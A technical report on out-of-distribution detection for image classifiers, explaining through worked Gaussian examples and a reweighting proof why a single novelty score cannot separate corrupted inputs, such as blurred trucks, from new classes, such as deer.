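# Why single-score out-of-distribution detectors cannot tell different kinds of distribution shift apart

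## Out-of-distribution scores and the kinds of shift

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. In use, it also receives inputs unlike those examples. Because it cannot decline to classify them, it assigns them to one of its classes anyway, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify such inputs. A detector runs alongside the classifier, computes a score for each input, and flags those whose score passes a threshold. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. Most methods developed since then still reduce the evidence to a single score.

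Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cars, trucks and buses, and its detector flags two pictures with the same score. One shows a truck, badly blurred because the camera's mounting has worked loose, and the other is a sharp picture of a deer. The classifier has a class for trucks, so an operator can try to recover the correct answer by sharpening the image, fixing the mounting, or adapting the classifier to blurred pictures. Sharpening doesn't help with the deer, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The operator should reject that prediction and, if deer are going to keep appearing, collect and label pictures of them and add a class.

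Adding a class can take little computation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did it without retraining the network, by averaging its internal features over the new examples and updating one shared matrix. But someone has to know that the detector flagged the inputs because they belong to a new class. In their review of safety engineering, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want a deployed system to have a plan for both the immediate response to an alert and the later repair. Such a plan is hard to write if a loose camera and an unknown animal produce the same alert. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a similar problem for a self-driving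 car, which may encounter familiar vehicles in fog and, on the same drive, obstacles absent from its training data.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured what happens when a system treats both kinds of input the same way. They studied test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps updating itself on unlabelled inputs while in use. Their model classified images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Half of each test batch was corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and the other half was equally corrupted photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A simple method called Tent, which updates the model to make more confident predictions on every input, raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%. It also made the unknown inputs harder to detect,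 lowering the AUROC, a measure of separation explained below, from 0.779 to 0.700.

Another method, UniEnt, first sorts the inputs into presumed known and unknown groups, then makes the model more confident on the first group and less confident on the second. It kept most of the accuracy gain (84.6%) and raised the AUROC to 0.872, even though its sorting identified only 77% of the unknown inputs. The harm from treating all inputs the same way depends on the data. When the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, Tent's AUROC fell only from 0.776 to 0.770.

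### What counts as a shift

Write $P(x, y)$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in training, and $Q(x, y)$ for the distribution at test time. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from $P$, and OOD if it comes from some $Q$ that differs from $P$. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define the two main kinds of difference as follows. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the rule linking input to label stays put:

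$$Q(x) \neq P(x), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x).$$

Under semantic shift the classes themselves are new. If $Y_P$ is the set of labels in training and $Y_Q$ the set at test time, then

$$Y_P \cap Y_Q = \emptyset,$$

so that $P(y) = 0$ for every $y$ in $Y_Q$. The blurred truck is a case of covariate shift, and more narrowly of corruption, meaning a covariate shift that comes from degrading the input. The deer is a case of semantic shift.

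These definitions are imprecise. If training never produces a blurred picture, $P(y \mid x)$ has no strict meaning for one, so the condition has to mean something like "a competent person would still call it a truck", which stops being true with enough blur. The definitions also describe distributions, so the kind of shift in a single picture depends on the process that produced it, and one process can cause both kinds at once. For example, a picture of a deer in fog can show a new class in a degraded image. *Back to Source* (2026), a paper on adaptation in changing conditions, treats this as the normal case, since fog affects known and unknown objects alike, and warns that a severe shift can move the features of both into one region where they are hard to separate.

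Researchers also disagree on how to define semantic shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as any change in $P(y \mid x)$, whether or not the inputs change. Yang and colleagues define it in their survey as a change in $P(y)$. That condition alone also covers label shift, where the known classes appear in new proportions, as when the vehicle classifier is moved to a bus station. No single picture of a bus is unusual there. Label shift is relevant below only as prevalence shift in batches of medical images.

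The meaning of "OOD" also varies. According to the same survey, most work reserves the term for new classes, on the grounds that a good model should cope with fog and blur. The exceptions are settings such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the model to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish two tasks in *ImageNet-OOD*. In new-class detection, the detector should flag the deer and never the truck. In failure detection, it should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. That always includes the deer, but it includes the truck only if the blur has caused a mistake. In this report, "OOD" covers both kinds of shift unless a study uses a different definition.

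For some inputs, the kind of shift is also ambiguous. Suppose the training classes are "dog" and "vehicle", and a picture of a cat arrives. A cat is not a dog, so this is semantic shift. But a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may well have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and on that reading the cat is an unusual animal whose correct label is already on the list. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". If we rename the first class from "dog" to "animal" and leave the training pictures and the network as they are, every score the detector computes for the cat stays the same, but the right response changes. So no detector can determine the kind of shift from the picture and the network alone, however many numbers it computes, and someone has to specify what the classes are for.

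### From score to flag

In statistical terms, the detector runs a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that $x$ came from $P$, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution. A test statistic is whatever function of $x$ the test bases its decision on. An OOD score $o(x)$ is a test statistic that consists of one number, and the decision rule is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } o(x) \geq \tau,$$

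where $\tau$ is the threshold. Papers differ on which way the score points. Here a higher score always means a more unusual input, and the formulas below have their signs turned round where necessary.

The usual way to choose $\tau$ uses no OOD data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the common practice of setting it so that a high fraction of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. At 95%, the detector also flags one ordinary input in twenty, so the operator's queue holds normal trucks as well as the blurred ones and the deer.

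To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. Ties count as half. The AUROC therefore depends only on the order of the scores. It is 0.5 at chance level and 1 for a perfect detector.

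The AUROC depends on which two groups are compared, and the standard comparison is between ID and OOD inputs. Here are made-up scores from two detectors for twelve pictures.

| Pictures | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp trucks (ID) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Blurred trucks | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Sharp deer | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |

Both detectors have an AUROC of 1 for ID against OOD, because every blurred truck and every deer scores higher than every sharp truck. For deer against blurred trucks, detector B's AUROC is also 1, but detector A does no better than chance. Of detector A's sixteen pairs, the deer scores higher in six, lower in six, and ties in four. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 2)/16 = 0.5. A detector with a perfect AUROC on the standard benchmark can therefore have any AUROC for separating the two kinds of shift.

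A single score can separate kinds of shift only as long as each kind stays within its own range. With Detector B, a second threshold at 9.5 would sort the flagged pictures correctly. But blur varies in degree. If a loosened mounting gets worse, the trucks' scores will probably rise past 10, and the second threshold will then misclassify them as deer.

### Four scores from a trained classifier

Much of the evidence on this question concerns scores that need nothing beyond an ordinary trained classifier. For an input $x$, such a network first computes a feature vector $z(x)$, the activations in its last layer before the output. From these it computes one raw output, or logit, $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

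$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The oldest of the four scores, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With the sign convention used here it is

$$o_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x).$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that classifiers tend, on average, to give a lower top probability to unfamiliar inputs, which makes that probability useful for detecting them. But it is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be in a prediction. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

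One reason is that softmax looks only at differences between logits. Add 5 to all of them and the probabilities do not change. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level, the energy:

$$o_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

Large logits make the sum large and the energy low, and training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. Energy and the maximum softmax probability are closely related, since $\log \max_c p_c(x)$ equals the energy plus the largest logit. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With probabilities that close to one, the largest logit must be about 11.2 for the first picture and 7.1 for the second, a difference that softmax largely removes.

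Energy discards other information. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits (3, 3, 0) for one input and (3.67, 0, 0) for another. Both inputs have an energy of −3.72, but the top probability is 0.49 for the first, because two classes are tied, and 0.95 for the second. The inputs lie on the same level set of the energy, meaning the set of all inputs with a given energy value, so no threshold on energy can separate them.

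The remaining two scores work on the features. Lee and colleagues fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to the features of each class, with its own centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$o_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, \delta_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta_c, \qquad \text{where } \delta_c = z(x) - \mu_c.$$

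This is a distance measured against the spread of the training data. If the features vary a lot in one direction (variance 4) and little in another (variance 0.25), then a displacement of 2 counts as 1 in the loose direction and 16 in the tight one. Sun and colleagues objected to the bell shape, having run a standard test of normality on the features and seen them fail it. Their nearest-neighbour score does without any assumed shape. It scales each feature vector to length one, giving $\bar z(x) = z(x)/\lVert z(x) \rVert$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $\bar z_{(k)}$:

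$$o_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \bar z(x) - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. If an input is far from the training data except for one stray example, its fiftieth neighbour is still distant, whereas its single nearest neighbour is close and would make the input look in-distribution.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither family measures what its users want to know. Scores built on logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign. Scores built on features measure how far the input lies from the training data in a space learned for telling the known classes apart. An input can come from an entirely different distribution and still look ordinary on both measures. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Because the network had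 never needed to tell dogs from cats, the features of the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. If a score can fail to detect that an input is out of distribution, it is unlikely to show what kind of shift the input represents.

Still, the four scores fail on different inputs. Sun and colleagues tested several on the same CIFAR-10 network, with each threshold set to pass 95% of ID pictures. The Mahalanobis score wrongly passed 9% of house numbers and 68% of pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, while energy passed 54% of the house numbers and 10% of the scenes. At least 45% of the house numbers must therefore have been flagged by Mahalanobis but passed by energy, compared with at most 10% of the scenes. In an even mixture of the two sets, an input with that combination is at least four times as likely to be a house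 number as a scene. Both sets consist of new classes, so this result separates two sources of OOD inputs but gives little evidence about whether the scores can tell blur from novelty.

Other detectors do not use a classifier. Some fit a generative model to the training inputs and score each new input by its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$. Others use a model to reconstruct the input and take the reconstruction error as the score.

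### The weak and the strong claim

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single score does not distinguish kinds of shift. The distinction matters to them because an operator may need to denoise an input, discard it or retrain on it. They also want finer categories than covariate and semantic shift, and treat each corruption and each foreign dataset as a separate OOD family because two corruptions may call for different repairs.

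The weak claim is the empirical one that the scores now in use do not separate kinds of shift. Different OOD families get scores that differ from the ID scores, as they should, but overlap with one another. Experiments can support this for particular detectors and families, and somebody could refute it by building a score that gives blurred trucks and deer reliably different values.

The strong claim is that no single score can tell different kinds of shift apart. Jaziri and colleagues support it with a mathematical proposition: for any one-number statistic, under a mild condition, there are two different shifted distributions that produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Designing a better score cannot avoid this result. However, the proposition shows only that every score fails to distinguish some pair of distributions, and leaves open whether any given score can distinguish blur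 from new classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) introduces DiffPath, a detector that summarises how a generative model transforms an image into noise. Its one-number version has a blind spot of this sort because it uses the length of a vector. If the pixel values run from −1 to 1 and every one of them changes sign, the vector also changes sign, but its length stays the same. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 pictures against their sign-flipped copies was 0.500. A version with six numbers, some of which keep the sign, reached 0.994. This does not establish the strong claim for these images, since one well-chosen number that kept the sign might also have separated them.

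A detector that computes several scores can still lose the distinction between kinds of shift if it combines them into one. Hu and colleagues argue that a single confidence or similarity score is unreliable for separating known from unknown inputs, because heavy corruption lowers the model's confidence on known classes while some unknown inputs receive high confidence. Their method computes one score for distance from the known classes and another for uncertainty, adds them with fixed weights, and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum may well be a better score than either one alone, but it is still a single score, so both claims apply to it. A middling sum can come from a large distance and low uncertainty or from a small distance and high uncertainty, and the sum alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

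## The proof that one score leaves some distributions indistinguishable

### Two shifts at the same distance

In the made-up scores above, detector A separated every shifted picture from the sharp trucks but could not tell deer from blurred trucks. A small example with known distributions makes it possible to compute such a failure exactly. Suppose a network describes each picture by two numbers. For sharp pictures of trucks, which are the training data, the two numbers vary independently around 0 with variance 1, so the pictures form a round cloud at the origin of the plane. Blur raises the first number and moves the whole cloud to (4, 0). Deer, the new class, have a high second number and form a cloud of the same shape around (0, 4). In symbols,

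$$P = \mathcal N\big((0,0), I\big), \qquad Q_{\text{blur}} = \mathcal N\big((4,0), I\big), \qquad Q_{\text{new}} = \mathcal N\big((0,4), I\big),$$

where $\mathcal N(m, I)$ is a Gaussian with centre $m$ and two independent coordinates of variance 1.

The score is the distance from the origin, $o(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. It represents several of the detectors described above. With a single class centred at the origin, the Mahalanobis score is the square of this distance, and the negative log-likelihood under $P$ is half the square plus a constant. All three scores rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

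A sharp truck lies farther out than $r$ with probability $e^{-r^2/2}$. An input at distance $r$ therefore outscores a random sharp truck with probability $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, and averaging over a cloud whose centre is at distance $d$ gives

$$\text{AUROC}(d) = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-d^2/4}.$$

For $d = 4$ this is 0.991, whether the data are the blurred trucks, the deer or any mixture of the two.

Suppose the detector has flagged a picture, and the operator wants to know whether it shows a blurred truck or a deer. Swapping the two coordinates of every point turns one cloud into the other and changes no distance, so the scores have the same distribution under both shifts. The AUROC for deer against blurred trucks is therefore 0.5, and no threshold, band of scores or other function of the score does better than chance. Comparing the two coordinates nearly always gives the right answer. For a blurred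 truck, $x_1 - x_2$ has mean 4 and variance 2, so the rule "blur if $x_1 > x_2$, otherwise deer" is right with probability $\Phi(4/\sqrt2) \approx 0.998$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By symmetry, it is right equally often for deer.

The equal distances make the failure exact, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Keep the deer at (0, 4) and let the blur vary in strength:

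| Centre of the blurred trucks | Blurred against sharp trucks, by distance | Deer against blurred trucks, by distance | Deer against blurred trucks, by $x_2 - x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.816 | 0.915 | 0.999 |
| (3, 0) | 0.947 | 0.756 | 1.000 |
| (4, 0) | 0.991 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| (5, 0) | 0.999 | 0.243 | 1.000 |
| (6, 0) | 1.000 | 0.081 | 1.000 |

With mild blur the deer usually score higher, and with severe blur the trucks do. An AUROC of 0.081 is as informative as one of 0.919, since the operator could reverse the rule, but the operator would have to know how strong the blur was to know when to reverse it. If half the blurred trucks are mild cases at (2, 0) and half are severe ones at (6, 0), the AUROC is the average of 0.915 and 0.081, or 0.498. In that mixture a middling score would still suggest a deer, but a camera that works loose gradually also produces middling blur, so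 such a score would no longer distinguish the two. The distance measures how severe a shift is, whatever its kind. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ separates the deer from the blurred trucks at every blur strength in the table without adjustment.

### The theorem and its extension

The clouds in the example happen to mirror each other, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a related failure exists for practically every score. Their result covers any test statistic, even one built with exact knowledge of $P$, as long as different inputs share each score value over a range that has positive probability under $P$. For any such score, there is a distribution $Q$, different from $P$, under which the score has exactly the same distribution as under $P$.

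It follows that the detector flags the same fraction of inputs from $Q$ as from $P$, whatever the threshold. In the language of testing, its power equals its false-positive rate, and the AUROC is 0.5. A better model of the training data would not help, because the theorem already grants the detector a perfect one. (Zhang and colleagues blame the failures of real generative models on something else, errors in the estimated density.)

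Their illustration uses the same Gaussian cloud, with the log-density as the score. They build one shifted distribution by drawing points from the cloud and flipping the sign of $x_2$ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, so that every point lies in the upper right or lower left quadrant. They build another by sliding each point around a circle centered at the origin until it reaches the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, which flattens the cloud into a line. Either change would be obvious in a plot, but neither alters any point's distance from the origin, so the log-densities are distributed exactly as before.

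Other statistics can detect these shifts. Suppose a point scores 1 if its coordinates have the same sign and 0 otherwise. This score gives an AUROC of 0.75 for the flipped cloud, since all of its points score 1 and only half of the original ones do. But it cannot detect some other shifts. Zhang and colleagues compare a test statistic to a projection. Two distributions in many dimensions can look identical along one axis, and choosing a different axis changes which pairs look identical. They conclude that a comparison of detectors means little until someone specifies which shifts the detectors should find.

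This theorem concerns detection, which compares $P$ with one alternative. Jaziri and colleagues extended it to two alternatives in the proposition behind the strong claim. Under the same condition, there are two distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, different from $P$ and from each other, such that the score has the same distribution under all three.

### The proof, step by step

The proof works by moving probability among inputs that share a score. This changes the distribution of inputs but leaves the distribution of scores the same.

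The level set $S_t$ contains all inputs with score $t$. By the condition, for a range of values $t$ that has positive probability, $P$ spreads the probability in $S_t$ over more than one input. So we can split each such $S_t$ into two parts, $A_t$ and $B_t$, with positive probabilities $a$ and $b$ given the score, where $a + b = 1$. In the Gaussian example, the level sets are circles around the origin. If $A_t$ is the right half of each circle and $B_t$ is the left half, then $a = b = 1/2$.

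Next, choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. To make $Q_1$, multiply the probability of every input in $A_t$ by $\lambda$, leave $B_t$ alone, and divide everything in the level set by the new total, $\lambda a + b$, so that the probabilities given the score again sum to one. To make $Q_2$, shrink $B_t$ instead and divide by $a + \lambda b$. The probability of being in $A_t$, given the score, is then

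$$P: \; a, \qquad Q_1: \; \frac{\lambda a}{\lambda a + b}, \qquad Q_2: \; \frac{a}{a + \lambda b}.$$

With $a = b = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the new total is 3/4 in both cases, so $A_t$ has weight $(1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3$ under $Q_1$ and $(1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3$ under $Q_2$. In the plane, the right half contains one third of the points from $Q_1$, half of those from $P$, and two thirds of those from $Q_2$.

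The last part of the construction fixes how often each score occurs. Give each level set as a whole exactly the probability it had under $P$, and change only how that probability is divided inside it. For any set $R$ of score values, writing $p_o$ for the distribution of the score under $P$,

$$Q_i\big(o(X) \in R\big) = \int_R \Big( \int q_i(dx \mid t) \Big)\, p_o(dt) = \int_R p_o(dt) = P\big(o(X) \in R\big).$$

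The inner integral equals one because of the renormalisation. If $R$ is the set of scores that the detector flags, the equation implies that the detector flags inputs from $P$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ at the same rate. Collecting a thousand inputs from one source doesn't help identify the source either if the detector reduces each input to its score before anyone compares them, because the thousand scores have the same joint distribution in all three cases.

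It remains to check that the three distributions really differ. For any $a$ and $b$ above zero, the weight of $A_t$ under $Q_1$ is less than $a$, and its weight under $Q_2$ is more than $a$, which is enough. The appendix by Jaziri and colleagues takes a slightly longer route and contains a slip. It uses a test function $f$ that equals 1 on $A_t$ and 1/2 on $B_t$, and compares its average value under the three distributions. For $P$ and $Q_2$ it gives the difference, at a fixed score, as

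$$\mathbb E_P[f \mid t] - \mathbb E_{Q_2}[f \mid t] = +\frac{\tfrac12 (1-\lambda)\,ab}{a + \lambda b}.$$

The sign of $P$ minus $Q_2$ should be negative. Since $f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \mathbf 1[x \in A_t]$, its average rises with the weight of $A_t$, and $Q_2$ raises that weight. In the numerical case, the averages are 3/4 under $P$, 2/3 under $Q_1$ and 5/6 under $Q_2$. So $P$ minus $Q_1$ is $+1/12$, as the appendix states, but $P$ minus $Q_2$ is $-1/12$. The printed signs also contradict the rest of the appendix. If both differences were $+1/12$, the averages under $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ would be equal, but the appendix's formula for $Q_1$ minus $Q_2$ correctly gives $-1/6$.

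The conclusion still holds, because the proof requires only a nonzero difference. The corrected expression is negative at every score where the construction changes anything, so the differences cannot cancel when summed over all scores. The sum is therefore negative, and $Q_2 \neq P$.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem is correct, but $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are very different from blurred trucks and deer. Both reweight the training distribution, so they contain only pictures it could have produced, but in different proportions, as if a collection of truck photographs came to include more trucks facing left. No picture is degraded or comes from a new class. The scores also look exactly like those of ordinary data, so the detector cannot detect either shift, whereas the operator has an alert to explain.

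The proof does not require the starting distribution to be $P$, and the construction comes closer to that situation if it starts from a distribution $D$ that the detector does flag. Reweighting $D$ within the level sets of the score gives two distributions, $D_1$ and $D_2$, whose scores have the same distribution as those of $D$. The detector then flags inputs from both as easily as it flags inputs from $D$, but the score carries no information about which of the two an input came from.

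In the Gaussian example, let $D$ be an equal mixture of blurred trucks and deer, and let $A_t$ be the part of each circle where $x_1 > x_2$. By symmetry, $a = b = 1/2$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, about 99% of the points from $D_2$ and about 1% of those from $D_1$ have $x_1 > x_2$, so comparing the two coordinates identifies the source about 99% of the time. When the score is distance from the origin, $D_1$ and $D_2$ each have an AUROC of 0.991 against sharp trucks and 0.5 against each other. The blurred trucks and the deer are also reweightings of $D$, with weights that vary smoothly around each circle instead of jumping at the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the example is an instance of the theorem with $D$ as the starting distribution.

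Even in this form, the theorem proves only that some such pair exists. The proof constructs the pair by fixing the score and then dividing its level sets, and this division need not match a distinction anyone cares about.

The proof also applies to detectors that use several scores. Jaziri and colleagues present the result as a consequence of collapsing a multidimensional difference into one dimension, but the argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If a vector of ten statistics replaces the score, each level set becomes the set of inputs that share all ten values, and the same splitting and reweighting works if those sets contain more than one input. For example, the vector $(|x_1|, |x_2|)$ cannot separate a cloud at (4, 0) from one at (−4, 0). In the same paper, Jaziri and colleagues propose DISC, a method that describes an input by many of a diffusion model's errors. The theorem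 applies to DISC too, wherever training inputs share the same description.

Conversely, a single number can avoid the theorem. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Reading those bits as one long integer gives every picture its own value, so the theorem's condition fails and any other statistic can be computed from the integer. Nobody would threshold this integer to detect anything, but the example shows that the loss comes from giving different inputs the same value. The number of outputs matters only because fewer outputs usually force more inputs to share a value. A vector with fewer than 768 entries of 32 bits each has fewer than 24,576 bits, so it must give the same value to some pair of possible CIFAR-10-sized pictures.

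So the theorem alone is no reason to prefer ten statistics to one. To justify using several, one has to show that they distinguish between the particular shifts at issue.

### One likelihood ratio for each kind of shift

When the possible shifts are known, the theory of sufficient statistics specifies exactly which numbers to keep. A statistic is sufficient for a set of distributions if, once its value is known, the rest of the input carries no further information about which distribution the input came from. According to *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a chapter of lecture notes from MIT, if all the distributions have densities with respect to a common measure, as Gaussians do, a statistic is sufficient exactly when it determines the likelihood ratio of every pair of them. The chapter also proves that for any decision rule that uses the whole input, there is one that uses only a sufficient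 statistic, perhaps with some added randomness, and has the same expected loss under every distribution in the set.

Suppose then that there are $k$ known alternatives $Q_1, \dots, Q_k$ with densities $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and compute the ratio $q_i(x)/p(x)$ for each. Dividing one of these by another gives the ratio between the two alternatives, so the $k$ ratios determine every pairwise one and are together sufficient. In the example they are, on the log scale,

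$$\log \frac{q_{\text{blur}}(x)}{p(x)} = -\tfrac12\big[(x_1 - 4)^2 + x_2^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[x_1^2 + x_2^2\big] = 4x_1 - 8,$$

$$\log \frac{q_{\text{new}}(x)}{p(x)} = 4x_2 - 8.$$

At (4, 0), the centre of the blurred trucks, the values are +8 and −8. At the centre of the deer they are −8 and +8, and at the origin both are −8. The distance from the origin is 4 at both centres.

The number of ratios needed depends on the number of alternatives, not the size of the input. If the network had produced 3,072 numbers per picture and the three clouds had differed only in the first two, the same two ratios would still be sufficient. The ratios require $p(x)$ to be positive. If the new class and the corruption both lie entirely where the training density is zero, both ratios are infinite there and their quotient is undefined. Taking the ratios against a mixture of all the distributions, instead of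 $P$ alone, avoids this.

Knowing the alternatives is not enough if the detector then merges the ratios. Suppose an engineer knows all three densities and builds the best possible detector for an equal mixture of blurred trucks and deer. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing one distribution against another, that detector thresholds the likelihood ratio of the mixture to $P$,

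$$g(x) = \tfrac12\big(e^{4x_1 - 8} + e^{4x_2 - 8}\big).$$

No score has a higher AUROC than $g$ for detecting this mixture, but the best score for detecting a shift isn't necessarily the best for identifying which shift occurred. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves $g$ unchanged, so $g$ has the same distribution for blurred trucks as for deer and separates them no better than the distance did.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, found a similar split between two quantities in a neighbouring problem. Their system should refuse OOD inputs and also refuse ID inputs that its classifier is likely to get wrong, while still accepting at least a required fraction of ID inputs. They proved that the best rule depends on the classifier's expected loss on the input, $r(x)$, and on the likelihood ratio of OOD to ID data, $g(x)$, through the sum

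$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1 - \alpha}\, g(x),$$

where $t$ is the required fraction and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative cost of accepting an OOD input. They conclude that existing single-score detectors are suboptimal for this task.

For fixed costs, one number is enough, because the optimal rule compares $s(x)$ with a threshold. The two quantities have to be kept separate only if the costs may change. For example, let $t = 0.9$, and suppose one picture is ambiguous to the classifier ($r = 0.5$, $g = 0.1$) while another is easy to classify but looks foreign ($r = 0.05$, $g = 0.7$). With $\alpha = 0.5$ the sums are 0.59 and 0.68, so the foreign picture is refused first. With $\alpha = 0.1$ they are 0.51 and 0.12, so the order is reversed. Someone who had stored only the first pair of sums could not calculate the second.

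### A single score that does tell them apart

Taken literally, the strong claim is false. Some single numbers sort sharp trucks, blurred trucks and deer quite well, and one of them, $x_1 - x_2$, comes from the likelihood ratios. The log-ratio between the two shifts is $(4x_1 - 8) - (4x_2 - 8) = 4(x_1 - x_2)$. If the operator knows that a picture is either a blurred truck or a deer, then $x_1 - x_2$ alone is a sufficient statistic for deciding which.

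This signed score has mean 0 for sharp trucks, 4 for blurred trucks and −4 for deer, with variance 2 in each case. Thresholds at −2 and 2 divide the line into regions for deer, sharp trucks and blurred trucks, in that order. The accuracies below assume that the three groups are equally common, and are shown with the best accuracies possible using the distance alone and using both coordinates.

| Rule | Sharp trucks | Blurred trucks | Deer | Average |
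|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the origin, threshold 2.51 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 0% | 63.6% |
| $x_1 - x_2$, thresholds −2 and 2 | 84.3% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| Both coordinates, nearest centre | 95.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.9% |

The distance rule must either give every flagged picture the same label, here "blurred truck", or choose at random, which yields the same average. The signed score does about seven points worse than the full pair of coordinates, mostly because it mistakes more sharp trucks for shifted pictures. The two-coordinate rule's remaining errors come from overlap between the clouds. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can be perfect when two distributions overlap, so no statistic would remove all these errors.

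A single number can even close the seven-point gap. If the two-coordinate rule outputs 0 for a sharp truck, 1 for a blurred truck and 2 for a deer, its output is a one-number statistic, and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 recover all 96.9%. The example is a little artificial, since the number only labels a decision that has already used both coordinates. Still, it rules out any version of the strong claim that is based only on the statistic being one-dimensional.

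Unlike the distance, $x_1 - x_2$ is informative at both its high and low ends. An ordinary OOD score runs from "usual" to "unusual", and every kind of shift pushes it the same way. Discarding the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ turns it into an ordinary score. $|x_1 - x_2|$ detects both shifts with an AUROC of 0.956, somewhat below the distance's 0.991, but no longer distinguishes between them.

The signed score $x_1 - x_2$ misses some shifts that the distance from the origin detects, a kind of failure that the theorem of Zhang and colleagues predicts. Suppose a third shift appears, centred at (3, 3). It raises both coordinates equally, so $x_1 - x_2$ has exactly the same distribution as it has for sharp trucks, and the signed score cannot detect the shift. The distance from the origin detects it with an AUROC of 0.994. An engineer who picks $x_1 - x_2$ assumes that blur and deer are the shifts that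 will occur. Using the distance requires no such assumption, because it depends only on the shape of the training cloud, and since that cloud is the same in every direction, so is the score. The practical obstacle is therefore that the score is a one-sided measure of unusualness, built without knowledge of which shifts will occur.

### What training data alone can teach

Most of the detectors described so far learn from ID data only, and the pair $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the proof shows a limit on what they can learn about future shifts. With $a = b = \lambda = 1/2$, an equal mixture of the two is exactly $P$. The AUROC against a mixture is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, and the AUROC of $P$ against itself is 0.5, so the AUROCs of any score against $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ add up to one. The best score against $Q_1$ treats points in the left half as unusual and reaches 0.583, but it gets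 only 0.417 against $Q_2$. The training data are identical in both cases, so a detector cannot use them to choose the right score.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of this sort of difficulty in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They count only new classes as OOD. They call detection learnable for a collection of ID and OOD pairs if some algorithm, trained only on ID examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector with enough examples, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. They proved that detection is not learnable when the collection contains all possible pairs, whether success is measured by expected loss or by AUROC. The result requires only that the algorithm has a real choice between detectors.

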